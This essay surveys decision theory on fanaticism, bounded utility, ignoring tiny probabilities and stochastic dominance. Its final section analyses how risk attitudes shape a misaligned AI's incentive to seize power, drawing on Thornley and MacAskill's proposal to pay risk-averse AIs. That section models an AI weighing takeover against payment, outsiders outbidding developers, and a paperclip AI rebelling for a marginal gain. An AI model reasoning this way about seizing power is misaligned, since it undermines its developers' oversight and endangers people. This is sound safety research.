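Wilkinson wants to turn this into a proof of fanaticism. Separability is the obvious principle to use, but Russell showed that it conflicts with stochastic dominance. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* therefore applies separability only when the background is statistically independent of both options, which rules out Russell's counterexample.

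Even the weaker principle can commit an agent to long shots. An agent might have to choose between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million. If our uncertainty about the value of ancient Egypt has thick enough tails and a spread of at least a million lives, adding that value to both options makes the long shot stochastically dominant. An agent that respects dominance must then choose the long shot, and if Egypt is irrelevant to the choice, it must do the same when Egypt is left out.

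This argument may prove too much. Wilkinson points out that it works for almost any two options with different expected values, so it rules out nearly all caution about moral value, even when no probability is small. Anyone who thinks such caution can be rational already has a reason to reject the principle. Barrett also objects that independence is rare in practice, because the same facts about physics or human nature could affect both how the Egyptians lived and what our choices will achieve.

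Neither reply helps with the simpler example, in which the agent may know exactly how many Egyptians had good lives. The agent could avoid the problem by applying its utility function only to the difference its choice makes. Barrett is attracted to judging options this way, though within a different theory. He admits that it sometimes means choosing a stochastically dominated option.

### Near the floor

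If utility also has a lower bound, further harm eventually stops mattering much. Let the utility of x billion people suffering for a year be −x/(x + 1), so a billion people suffering has a utility of −0.5. The agent would rather toss a coin between nobody suffering and 10⁸⁰ people suffering than accept the suffering of a billion for certain. The worse outcome has a utility just above −1, so the coin toss's expected utility is slightly above −0.5.

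Beckstead and Thomas describe a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, 10¹⁰ people suffer for a year on heads, and one person has an enjoyable day on tails. In the second, 10⁸⁰ people suffer for a year on heads, and that person has two enjoyable days on tails. If the suffering of 10¹⁰ people already brings the agent's utility close to its lower bound, the agent chooses the second gamble for the extra enjoyable day.

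Beckstead and Thomas consider this worse than the corresponding caution about gains, and they seem right. A person might be satisfied with a good enough future, but it is hard to find a reason why extra suffering should matter less as the total grows. But removing the lower bound on utility brings back recklessness about harms. The agent might then accept 1,000 years of certain misery to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a much longer period of misery.

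### Where should the ceiling be?

Raising the ceiling far enough might make the strange choices near it unimportant, but it also makes the agent accept gambles with smaller chances of winning. Our agent gives 1,000 lives a utility of about one millionth of its maximum, so it won't give them up for less than about a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however large. If its ceiling were a trillion times higher and the first 1,000 lives kept the same utility, it would give them up for a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of a large enough prize.

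The height of the ceiling thus determines which goods the agent will never stake on a fair coin toss, whatever the prize. If saving nobody has a utility of zero, these include any good with half the maximum utility, which for our agent is saving a billion lives. People could place their own ceiling by asking which goods they would refuse to stake. Their answers might rule out some ceilings, but they seem very unlikely to identify a particular number of lives.

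A bound on utility would be less arbitrary if value itself had a natural limit. The value of additional good lives seems unlikely to have one, since the last person saved has as much to lose as the first. A defender of bounded utility can accept that every life has equal value and bound only utility, which also reflects the agent's attitude to risk. Barrett leaves open whether this removes the arbitrariness or only moves it elsewhere.

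Barrett would reject fanaticism by ignoring very small probabilities instead of bounding utility, so he has to answer a similar question about where to put the threshold. He answers that the threshold is vague. Just as no single grain of sand makes a heap, no single trade with the devil turns a reasonable chance into a negligible one. An agent with bounded utility could give the same answer about where to put the ceiling, but may need it less, because the devil's offers lose their appeal gradually.

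Uncertainty about whether there should be a ceiling at all causes more trouble. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent that gives some credence to several moral theories, each of which ranks gambles by expected utility. The agent also maximizes expected utility, and it prefers one option to another whenever every theory ranks the first at least as high and some theory ranks it higher. A theorem of Harsanyi's then implies that the agent's utility is a positively weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If even one theory sets no ceiling on the value of saving lives, and the others also count saving lives as good, the sum has no ceiling either. Even an agent that is 99.9% confident in a ceiling would therefore be reckless. It could avoid this by following only the theory it finds most plausible, but then it would no longer be applying expected utility theory to its moral uncertainty.

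Barrett replies to the overall case for fanaticism by pointing out that fanatics have many of the same problems. They can't combine stochastic dominance with full indifference to the background either, and they pay for useless swaps of St. Petersburg tickets. Bounded utility does better on this last point than Barrett's own approach, which is open to other money pumps. He concedes that he has not fully assessed bounded utility and that some people may find it the best option.

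### Does a ceiling prevent fanaticism?

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that bounded utility doesn't rule out all the choices that critics of fanaticism find absurd. In real long shots, the good outcome is usually possible even if the agent does nothing, and acting only makes it slightly more likely. For example, a vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning, which may already be around 50%. Someone who won't give up a sure benefit for a one-in-a-billion chance of a wonderful future should presumably also refuse to give it up to raise the chance of that future from 50% to 50.0000001%.

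Tarsney turns this into a general principle. For some improvement and some small probability, the agent always prefers making every possible outcome better by that improvement to moving that much probability, or less, from a worse outcome to a better one. This must hold however much better the better outcome is. He then proves that no agent can follow this principle and also satisfy three very weak conditions:

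- For every outcome, there is a better one.
- The agent prefers a better outcome for certain to a worse outcome for certain.
- The agent's strict preferences never form a cycle.

To see why, suppose the improvement is one more life saved, and the agent ignores changes in probability of up to a third. The table shows how many lives each option saves in three equally likely states.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
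|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

To get from A to B, we save one more life in every state and then four fewer in state 1. The agent cares more about the sure extra life, so it prefers B to A. For the same reason, it prefers C to B and D to C. But A saves four people for certain and D only three, so it also prefers A to D.

Nobody would disregard a probability of a third, but the proof works for any number of states. With a million equally likely states, each step saves one more life in every state but also loses 1,000,001 lives in one state, a different state each time. An agent that disregards one-in-a-million probabilities accepts every step and ends up saving one fewer person for certain.

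A bounded utility function that always rises satisfies all three conditions, so it must sometimes favor the small shift. Suppose our agent can either save a million people whatever else happens or raise the chance of a vast, happy future by two in a million. It saves the million if that future would otherwise be impossible, but raises the chance if it is already 99.9%. In the second case, the agent expects utility to be near its upper bound, where a million more lives add almost nothing, so saving them adds much utility only in the remaining 0.1% of cases.

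Someone who wants to keep the general principle has to give up one of the conditions. If an agent's utility function became completely flat at, say, a trillion long and happy lives, the agent would be indifferent to saving another person in a world that good, even if it could do so without risk. Tarsney finds this implausible. He is slightly more open to cyclic preferences, because if an agent disregards only differences below 1 in 10¹⁵, its shortest cycle could have at least 10¹⁵ steps, which would make it very hard to exploit.

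Tarsney's proof seems sound, and its conditions are hard to deny. But the proof counts against the general principle more than against bounded utility, because no other theory that meets the conditions can satisfy the principle either. Bounded utility still rules out giving up every sure good for a tiny chance of a better one, which is what most people mean by rejecting fanaticism.

For those who want to resist long shots further, Tarsney suggests leaving some preferences open. In the table, an agent might begin with only the preference for A over D. It could swap A for B and then B for C, committing each time to rank the new option at least as high as the old one. It would then have to refuse D, because it now ranks C at least as high as A, which it prefers to D. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends a broader version of this view, on which an agent can rationally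 take any of a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but not the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism or its opposite.

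## Can an agent ignore tiny probabilities, or rely on stochastic dominance alone?

An agent with unbounded utility could still resist long shots by treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested for the St. Petersburg game. Or it could stop comparing expectations and reject only those options that another option stochastically dominates. The first rule is surprisingly hard to state without absurd results, and the second seems at first to permit almost anything.

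### Choosing a threshold

Buffon's threshold for ignoring a probability was 1 in 10,000, and Condorcet's was 1 in 144,768. Condorcet's figure was the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, which he thought nobody would worry about. Regulators who follow a de minimis principle similarly ignore a sufficiently small risk or treat it very differently from larger ones.

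*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discusses two modern defenders of probability discounting. Bradley Monton holds that people ought to ignore small enough probabilities, while Nicholas Smith holds only that they may. Smith wanted a finite value for the Pasadena game. When a choice has finitely many outcomes, he allows a threshold below all of their probabilities, so discounting might never affect such a choice. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he lets people set their own within reason. At that threshold, only the first 50 tosses of the St. Petersburg game matter, and the game is worth about $50.

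Monton's main reason for ignoring tiny probabilities is that we live only once. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* illustrates this with a choice between a sure 990 and a gamble that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a million and otherwise loses 10. The gamble has the higher expectation, 990.01, but anyone who takes it once will almost certainly lose. Living only once is a good reason to care about what will probably happen, but not a reason to ignore probabilities below some threshold. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is too large even for Buffon to ignore, and Rhoda, who maximizes risk-weighted expected utility, would refuse the gamble without ignoring any probability.

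Wherever the threshold is, an agent will make strange choices at probabilities just above it. In Bostrom's story, Pascal gives a mugger his wallet for a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of an enormous reward. With Monton's threshold, Pascal would refuse that offer, but he would accept it if the mugger persuaded him that the chance was 1 in a quadrillion. A vague threshold makes the boundary less abrupt, but Pascal would still hand over his wallet at odds clearly above it.

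### Which small probabilities?

An agent who uses what Kosonen calls naive discounting deletes each outcome whose probability is below a threshold, rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to one, and then maximizes expected utility. Suppose a lottery has a million equally likely prizes, each of a different value. With Buffon's threshold, the agent would ignore every prize and have nothing left to evaluate.

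The agent could count equally good prizes as one outcome, but here no two prizes are equally good. It could also lower its threshold for this lottery. But a lower threshold wouldn't help if a dart could hit any point on a board and each point gave a different utility, because every point has a probability of zero.

Naive discounting also makes an agent indifferent between nothing and a tiny chance of a fortune. The agent can avoid this by using the ignored outcomes to break ties, but a tie-breaker doesn't help in the next example. To keep the numbers simple, the threshold is an unrealistic 3%, utility is proportional to money, and one draw from 100 tickets decides both gambles.

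| | Tickets 1–49 | Ticket 50 | Ticket 51 | Tickets 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B pays more than A on ticket 50 and the same on every other ticket. But the chance of $100 is below 3% in both gambles, so the agent deletes it. That leaves A with a 50/99 chance of $10, worth about $5.05, and B with a 49/98 chance of $10, worth $5.00, so the agent chooses A.

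Kosonen examines three more careful rules, all of which use ordinary expected utility to break ties:

- State discounting: the agent groups together the tickets on which the options pay the same amounts, and ignores any group whose total probability is below the threshold.
- Stochastic discounting: the agent starts with the smallest gain and adds each improvement multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well, but stops when this chance falls below the threshold. It treats losses in the same way.
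- Tail discounting: the agent lines up the outcomes from worst to best, cuts the threshold probability off each end, and rescales the rest.

With tail discounting and a 3% threshold, the agent evaluates B as follows:

1. It cuts 3 percentage points from the bottom, so the chance of $0 falls from 49% to 46%.
2. It cuts 3 points from the top. This removes the 2% chance of $100 and one point from the chance of $10, which falls to 48%.
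3. The remaining probabilities add up to 94%, so B is worth 0.48/0.94 × $10 ≈ $5.11.

Cutting A the same way leaves the same gamble, so the two are tied. The agent then picks B for its higher ordinary expectation. State discounting and stochastic discounting also produce a tie here and lead to B.

State discounting has a different problem, which shows up with a threshold of 2%:

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Tickets 3–100 |
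|---|---|---|---|
| X | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When the agent compares X with Y, tickets 1 and 2 form one group with a probability of 2%, just enough to count. X is worth $20, so the agent prefers it to Y. When it compares Y with Z, ticket 1 forms its own group and is too unlikely to count, so the agent prefers Y's $10 to Z's $1. When it compares Z with X, tickets 1 and 2 are in separate groups, so the agent ignores both and prefers Z's $1 to X's $0. Its preferences therefore form a cycle. The agent could avoid the cycle by grouping the tickets once for all three options, but then it would choose Y from the three and X over Y if Z were unavailable.

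Under tail discounting, the agent evaluates each gamble on its own, so its preferences don't form cycles. But tail discounting can make Pascal vulnerable to the mugger again. Suppose Pascal thinks he has a 10% chance of going to Heaven, which would be better than anything the mugger offers. The mugger's reward is then no longer among the very best outcomes that tail discounting cuts off, so it counts at its full value. Pascal will hand over his wallet if the mugger promises a large enough reward.

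Discounters seem to face a general dilemma. The lottery with a million prizes shows that they need a way to tell which unlikely outcomes matter. If their method counts unlikely outcomes too readily, it leads to choices as fanatical as an expected utility maximizer's, and if it depends on which options they are comparing, it can lead to cyclic preferences. Pascal could try to avoid this dilemma by ignoring unlikely changes from the status quo instead of unlikely final outcomes, but as Kosonen points out, he would then sometimes have to choose a stochastically dominated option.

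### Small risks that add up

Rethink Priorities describes an objection to ignoring tiny probabilities from the philosopher Richard Chappell. An asteroid is about to end all life on Earth. A billion people can each fire a missile at moderate cost, and each missile has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting the asteroid. If they all fire, the chance that at least one missile works is about 63%. But if everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody fires.

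The same thing can happen to one agent over time. Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that such series of choices are part of why it is irrational to neglect tiny probabilities. For example, someone who ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to earn a dollar. If the offer is repeated a million times, they will keep accepting it and probably die. Smith and Monton replied that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together.

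This reply works for the dollar offers, but it makes the right choice depend on things that seem irrelevant. Someone with the only missile launcher would have no reason to fire it, but they should fire if a billion other people also had launchers, even if they could not affect what the others did. So discounters face their own version of the problem about ancient Egyptians, and they must also explain which choices are similar enough to count together.

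Small risks can also add up across people. In Kosonen's example, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person has a negligible chance of being hit, but the bullet will probably hit someone. If we ignore small chances for each person separately, the shot is better for everybody. To avoid approving of it, discounters must add up the risk across people before they apply the threshold, and so give up the principle that an option is better overall if it is better for each person.

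### Paying to keep a terrible gamble

Kosonen's most serious objection is a money pump. The threshold is again 2%, and the agent uses stochastic discounting.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Tickets 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| Reckless | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 |

The agent ignores the 1% chance of losing a million dollars. It values Reckless at 99 cents and Careful at 98 cents, so it prefers Reckless, however large the loss. But if it learned that its ticket was 1 or 2, it would prefer Careful, because Reckless would then be an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1 million. These preferences violate Independence.

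Suppose the agent holds Reckless and will be allowed to switch to Careful if its ticket turns out to be 1 or 2. It knows that it would switch, so it is in effect holding Careful, which is worth 98 cents. It will therefore pay half a cent to give up the right to switch. It could have had Reckless for free by never switching, and, worse, the right it gave up was its only protection against a disaster.

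A resolute agent would save the half cent, but only by keeping Reckless after learning that it has an even chance of losing a million dollars. Kosonen calls this untenable. When Rhoda was resolute, she only had to take a sure $1 million over a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which many people would do anyway. Evaluating similar choices together doesn't help either, because the agent doesn't face a series of them here.

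With Monton's threshold, the agent would almost never be in this position, but it would still be committed in advance to accepting an even chance of any loss, however large, for the sake of a dollar. Someone with unbounded utility who ignores no probabilities can also be exploited, as Lin was in Long Beach, so the money pump alone does not show that discounting is worse.

### Ignoring what we cannot estimate

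Rethink Priorities thinks discounting is easier to defend if it applies only to some small probabilities. We know the chance that a fair coin lands tails 99 times before its first heads, because we know how coins work. We have no similar model in which one mugger in a quadrillion tells the truth. Our small probability for the mugger's story reflects a vague doubt about what kind of world we live in, and our evidence may be too coarse to distinguish one in 10¹⁵ from one in 10²⁰. Rethink Priorities argues that in such cases we sometimes have good reason to round the probability down to zero.

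This avoids several of the objections. The threshold is no longer arbitrary, since it depends on where our evidence becomes too weak to tell probabilities apart. The people with missiles should fire, because they know their chances.

But the defense doesn't apply to the St. Petersburg game, where all the chances are known. It also doesn't clearly justify choosing zero. If our evidence can't distinguish a probability of one in 10¹⁵ from zero, we have no more reason to use zero than to use one in 10¹⁵. If the mugger promises 10²⁰ happy days, the expected gain is then somewhere between zero and 100,000 days. At most, the defense shows that refusing the mugger is permissible. Rethink Priorities also offers that weaker conclusion, which seems much easier to defend.

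### Forbidding only dominated options

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Christian Tarsney proposes that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no other available option stochastically dominates it, a rule that makes many long shots optional.

Almost all decision theorists agree that an agent should never choose a stochastically dominated option. The claim that this is the only rule is controversial, because it would permit someone to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 people over a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

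Tarsney answers that someone who cares about the total value in the world is very unsure how much value there is apart from their own choice. This background uncertainty can make the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant, even if it would not be dominant without that uncertainty.

Take an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, compared with doing nothing. Now add the value of everything else in the world, measured in lives, and choose any target for the total. The gamble can affect whether the total reaches the target in two ways:

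- It helps if it succeeds and the background is below the target by no more than two lives.
- It hurts if it fails and the background is at or above the target by less than one life.

Because success and failure are equally likely, the gamble dominates if, for every target, the background is more likely to be in the two-life range just below the target than in the one-life range just above it. The lower range is twice as wide, so this condition fails only if the probability rises very steeply from the lower range to the upper one.

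For example, suppose the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale is the distance over which the probability density falls by a factor of about 2.7. With a scale of 10 lives, the chances of reaching various totals, measured from the peak, are as follows:

| Target | Do nothing | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 97.5% | 97.6% |
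| −10 | 81.6% | 82.3% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| +10 | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| +30 | 2.5% | 2.6% |

The gamble is also better at every other target, so it dominates. Any scale above about 2.08 lives would be enough. This number is the gamble's riskiness, the measure Mu and colleagues used for small bets.

A normal distribution is not enough for stochastic dominance, however wide it is, because its tails fall off faster and faster. With a standard deviation of 10 lives, the gamble slightly lowers the chance of reaching any target more than about 48 lives below the average. The total has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being that low, but lowering the chance of reaching even one target rules out dominance.

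### The theorems about background noise

Tarsney's sufficiency theorem extends this reasoning to other choices. We first compare the two options' chances of reaching each payoff level, leaving out the background. The first option's advantage is the sum of the differences over the levels where its chance is higher, and its disadvantage is the sum over the levels where its chance is lower. With the background included, the first option dominates if the ratio of advantage to disadvantage is larger than the greatest factor by which the background density changes over a distance equal to the range of possible payoffs.

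For the gamble with two lives and one death, the advantage is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the disadvantage is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the ratio is 2. The payoffs span three lives, so the gamble dominates if the background density never changes by as much as a factor of two within three lives. If the background has thick enough tails, stretching it brings the factor by which its density changes over that range toward one. With enough stretching, any option with a higher expected value than another will dominate it.

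Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2020), in *Stochastic Dominance under Independent Noise*, discovered the same phenomenon independently. They prove that if one gamble has a higher finite expectation than another, there is some independent noise that, when added to both, makes the first stochastically dominate the second. Adding more independent noise never undoes this dominance. The noise can be almost entirely normally distributed, but a small part of it must have thick tails. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, they construct suitable noise with a standard deviation of $3,525, which they consider plausible for someone exposed to unemployment or changes in house prices.

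They also show that adding a single source of noise to every gamble in a finite list can make each one stochastically dominate those with lower expected value. An agent that has that much background risk and respects dominance must choose from the list as if it were risk-neutral.

Independent background risk normally doesn't change a CARA agent's choices. But if the agent would refuse the $12 bet without background risk, any background risk that makes the bet dominant has such a thick lower tail that the agent's expected utility is minus infinity whatever it chooses, so expected utility gives it no reason to refuse.

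### When is a long shot optional?

Tarsney's rule is less fanatical than maximizing expected value because background uncertainty doesn't always make the option with the higher expectation dominant. His necessity theorem shows that one option can dominate another only if its largest advantage in probability at any payoff level, leaving out the background, exceeds its largest disadvantage at any level after the background has spread that disadvantage out. A long shot's largest advantage is no more than its chance of success, however big the prize.

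An agent might have to choose between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of saving two billion. The long shot will almost certainly leave the total one life lower than the sure option would. That one life determines whether the total reaches a given target only if the background falls in one particular one-life range. For the long shot to dominate, no such range can have a probability above about one in a billion, so a Laplace background must have a scale of at least 500 million lives. Below that, the agent may refuse the long shot, however large the prize. By the sufficiency theorem, the long shot does dominate once the scale exceeds about 2.9 billion lives.

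This gives the agent a kind of threshold without anyone picking a number, but its position depends on where the agent's uncertainty is most concentrated. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the future might contain 10⁵² lives. Suppose someone takes this seriously but also thinks there is a 10% chance that civilization ends soon, and that if it does, the total value will fall within a range of 10 billion lives. Some one-life range must then have a probability of at least 1 in 100 billion. This person may save one life for certain rather than accept any gamble with a lower chance of success than that. Monton would have them consider chances as small as 1 in 2 quadrillion.

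Tarsney's rule is therefore more principled than a fixed threshold, but it violates separability. As in Wilkinson's example of the Indus Valley, uncertainty about lives the agent can't affect might make taking a long shot obligatory, and learning how many such lives there are could make it optional again. Tarsney accepts this consequence.

The results also assume that the background is independent of the agent's choice and its outcome, so Barrett's objection that such independence is rare applies here too. Suppose our gamble saves two lives only if the world is already better than average, and causes a death otherwise. It then makes the worst totals even worse, so it can't dominate doing nothing, however uncertain the background is. If it instead succeeds only in worse-than-average worlds, it makes the highest totals less likely, so it doesn't dominate then either.

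A weaker correlation between the gamble and the background need not prevent dominance. If the background is spread out widely enough, the gamble still dominates as long as its chance of success stays clearly above one third at every level of the background, which keeps its expected value positive at each level.

### What the rule leaves undecided

When the background risk is narrow or has thin tails, stochastic dominance leaves many choices open, and an agent can make a series of permissible choices that leaves it worse off. Without background risk, for example, it may swap a sure $40 for an even chance of $100 or nothing, since neither option dominates the other. It may then swap that gamble for a sure $39, ending up with a dollar less than it started with. Gustafsson uses similar cases to argue for Completeness. The agent can avoid the loss by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything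 worse, but Tarsney's rule would then need a further condition about past choices.

The definition of dominance itself needs repair when some outcomes are incomparable. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, gives the example of Inga, who wants good coffee and a quiet place to write. Neither is better than the other for her, and they aren't equally good. She can choose between two cafés:

| | Both | Coffee only | Quiet only | Neither |
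|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percolator | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Quixote's | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The usual definition of stochastic dominance compares the chances of doing at least as well as each possible outcome. Both cafés offer a 2/3 chance of something at least as good as coffee only, and a 2/3 chance of something at least as good as quiet only. The Percolator has a higher chance of offering both coffee and quiet, so it dominates Quixote's. But a third of the time Inga will find the Percolator closed and lose most of her writing day. If that loss is bad enough, Quixote's is clearly better.

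Russell fixes this by also comparing the cafés on sets of outcomes. A set counts if, whenever it contains an outcome, it also contains every outcome at least as good. The set "coffee, quiet or both" qualifies. Quixote's is certain to provide something in that set, but the Percolator has only a 2/3 chance of doing so. Therefore, neither café dominates the other.

Some infinite values cause a similar problem. Russell imagines a Hell with endlessly many circles, each better than the last, and a Heaven with endlessly many circles, each worse than the last. One act leads to Hell but, for any circle of Hell you name, is certain to lead to a better one. Another leads to Heaven but, for any circle of Heaven you name, is certain to lead to a worse one. For each circle, the two acts have the same chance of doing at least that well, so by the usual definition the first act is at least as good as the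 second. The repaired definition also compares the chances of reaching Heaven at all, which are 0 for the first act and 1 for the second.

The two definitions agree when real numbers can represent the value of every outcome, as Tarsney assumes, so his theorems still hold. But when outcomes are incomparable, the repaired definition makes his rule more permissive. The rule then permits Inga to go to either café, however terrible it would be for her to find the Percolator closed.

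## How do risk attitudes and bounded goals change an AI's incentive to seize power?

A powerful AI agent might end up with goals that its developers never intended. It could pursue them modestly while cooperating with people, or try to seize control and pursue them without restraint. The attempt might fail, so the agent is choosing between gambles, and how attractive the attempt is depends on which theory of risk is used to evaluate it.

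In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest a way to make seizing power unattractive to AIs. Developers would train AIs to be risk-averse in resources, such as money and computing power, and pay them for their work. They would still try to give their AIs good goals, but if that failed, the AIs would usually prefer a reliable salary to a risky rebellion.

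### Half of everything, or $394

Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the world and gets nothing if it fails. If it is risk-neutral in resources, it values the attempt as much as a guaranteed half of all resources, so people would have to offer it more than half to make it cooperate. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will keep their word, they would have to offer more than 0.5/0.51, or about 98% of all resources. An AI that received so much might soon be able to take the rest, and it might never believe the offer.

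Now suppose the AI has the CARA utility function 1 − e^(−αw) with α = 0.01 per dollar, like the agent that takes a sure $40 over an even chance of $100. A successful takeover would bring its utility almost to the ceiling of 1, so the attempt has an expected utility of about 0.5. A 51% chance of receiving x dollars is better if

0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This means e^(−0.01x) < 0.01/0.51, so x > 100 ln 51 ≈ $393.18. An offer of $394 is enough, however much the AI could gain by taking over.

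In general, if the AI thinks payment has a probability of q and a successful takeover a probability of s, the offer must exceed (1/α) ln(q/(q − s)). With α = 0.01, this gives:

| Chance of successful takeover | Chance of payment | Offer must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | $69 |
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 90% | 99% | $240 |
| 99% | 99.9% | $471 |
| 99% | 98% | no offer works |

The $394 is a present value, equivalent to about 10¢ a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying much more than the minimum because developers may misjudge how cautious or trusting the AI is, and because the AI's own interests may matter morally.

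A far less cautious AI, with α = 0.000001, would need an offer 10,000 times larger, about $3.93 million or roughly $1,000 a day. That could still be a bargain for the work of a very capable AI. This AI is nearly risk-neutral about small sums. It is indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001.

Too much caution can also make an agent prefer a theft that is likely to succeed over a less certain payment, however large. An agent with α = 0.1 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, which has an expected utility of 0.63, than accept a 51% chance of any payment, which can't be worth more than 0.51. For the agent with α = 0.01, the theft is worth only 0.09, so it would prefer a 51% chance of a large enough payment.

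Payment could also persuade a cautious AI to do work that weakens its position. If a task would lower its chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of everything in return, while the agent with α = 0.01 would want about $2.

### Other attitudes to the same gamble

Most kinds of caution don't make an AI nearly this cheap to pay off. In the next table, everything is worth $1 quadrillion, and the AI keeps $1,000 if its takeover fails or nobody pays it. The first three agents have utility proportional to money.

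| Agent | Offer needed if payment is certain | If payment has a 51% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 50% of everything | 98% of everything |
| Rhoda, r(p) = p² | 25% of everything | 96% of everything |
| Gul's agent, β = 0.5 | 40% of everything | 98% of everything |
| Logarithmic utility | $1 billion | 58% of everything |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | $69 | $393 |

Rhoda's caution applies to the payment as well as to the takeover, so it does little to deter a takeover when she thinks both are about equally likely to fail. Making her more cautious doesn't fix this. With r(p) = p³⁰, she would give up a 50% chance of everything for a guaranteed billionth of it. But if the payment had only a 51% chance of arriving, she would want it to be 55% of everything.

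If an AI's utility has no ceiling, a larger prize for seizing power always requires a larger offer to keep it cooperating, and even a remote chance of the prize can be attractive. A risk-neutral AI would give up a certain $394 from cooperating for a 4 in 10 trillion chance of a quadrillion dollars. The CARA agent would need a chance of more than 98% to make the same trade.

Ignoring tiny probabilities makes no difference when the chance of success is 50%. It might not stop the risk-neutral AI from attempting takeover with a 4 in 10 trillion chance of success either, since that is well above Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion. An agent that rejects only stochastically dominated options could choose either option here, because neither dominates the other. However, enough background uncertainty could make takeover dominant, and the agent would then have to attempt it.

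Thornley and MacAskill also prefer constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) because a CARA agent doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. Trainers can tell whether it is choosing correctly without knowing how much it owns or expects to earn. It also stays cautious when it faces repeated bets or has many copies.

### Why a ceiling is not enough

Every constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility function has an upper bound, but with a risk-aversion coefficient of α = 10⁻¹², people would have to offer the AI almost $4 trillion in the main example. The AI's incentive to seize power depends on how close to that bound people can bring its utility by paying it.

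An AI with a very modest goal may be close to its ceiling already and still want to take over. Suppose it cares only about whether a particular paperclip exists at the end of the year, with a utility of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If the AI cooperates, the paperclip has a 0.999 chance of surviving. If it controlled the world, it could guard the paperclip better and raise the chance to 0.9999. If a failed takeover means losing the paperclip, the attempt pays when

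0.9999s > 0.999,

or when s, the chance of success, is above about 99.91%. A sufficiently powerful AI would then take control of the world for the sake of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The threshold is this high only because failure would be so bad for the AI's goal. If the paperclip still had a 0.998 chance of surviving after a failed attempt, the AI would rebel whenever its chance of success exceeded about 53%. A modest goal therefore offers little protection unless rebellion puts that goal at risk, and paying the AI gives it something to lose by rebelling.

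Developers might prefer to pay an AI in points that they control, which would cost them nothing. Thornley and MacAskill object that an AI trained to want points might also want other things. If it also valued paperclips in a way that made it risk-neutral in resources, it could have a strong reason to rebel even if it had all the points it wanted. Real resources are useful for almost any goal, so training an AI to be cautious about them should also constrain its risk attitude toward whatever else it values.

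### When payment might fail

The most obvious difficulty is an AI that is almost certain it could seize power. If it puts its chance at 99.9%, it will cooperate only if it is more than 99.9% confident of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill reply that weaker AIs will probably come first, and that even a very capable AI may suspect that an apparent opportunity to seize power is a test. Developers could pay these AIs to reveal their goals and to help align their successors. This is a good plan for a transitional period, but it protects people in the long run only if that help produces aligned successors in time.

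Risk aversion might also only delay an AI's attempt to seize power. A risk-neutral AI might try early, while its chances were poor, and a failed attempt could alarm governments far more than a confession that an AI made in a laboratory for money. But a risk-neutral AI won't give up a good salary for an attempt that is very unlikely to succeed unless the prize is large enough, and the attempts that give the clearest warnings are likely to be the ones that come closest to succeeding. Relying on such warnings seems much more dangerous than paying AIs to confess, even if the confessions persuade fewer people.

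If $394 can buy an AI's cooperation, other people or other AIs could try to buy it too, but they can't succeed just by offering more. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay $394 and a 50% chance that an outsider will pay what it offers, it prefers the developers' offer even if the outsider offers the whole universe. Thornley and MacAskill expect developers to be more credible than outsiders because developers can build a record of keeping their promises. But an outsider whom the AI trusts more would have the same advantage. If the AI thought the outsider had a 60% chance of paying instead, the outsider could win with an offer of $200, and the developers could not win the AI back by raising their offer.

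Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility has no lower bound, so an AI with this utility might seize power to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the AI values each blue paperclip like a dollar gained and each red one like a dollar lost.

Thornley and MacAskill add an independent 20% risk of 2,000 red paperclips to their main example. Only a successful takeover would prevent this. Rebelling cuts the risk to 10%, but an AI that cooperates and receives $394 can make 394 blue paperclips, which reduces the disutility of the catastrophe by a factor of about 51. If an unmitigated catastrophe counts as 1, the expected harm is:

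- Rebel: 0.10.
- Cooperate: 0.098 without payment, plus 0.102/51.4 with payment, or about 0.09998.

The AI still cooperates, but only by a small margin, and only because it can spend its money during a catastrophe. A larger payment could not reduce the harm below 0.098, but greater trust could reduce it a lot.

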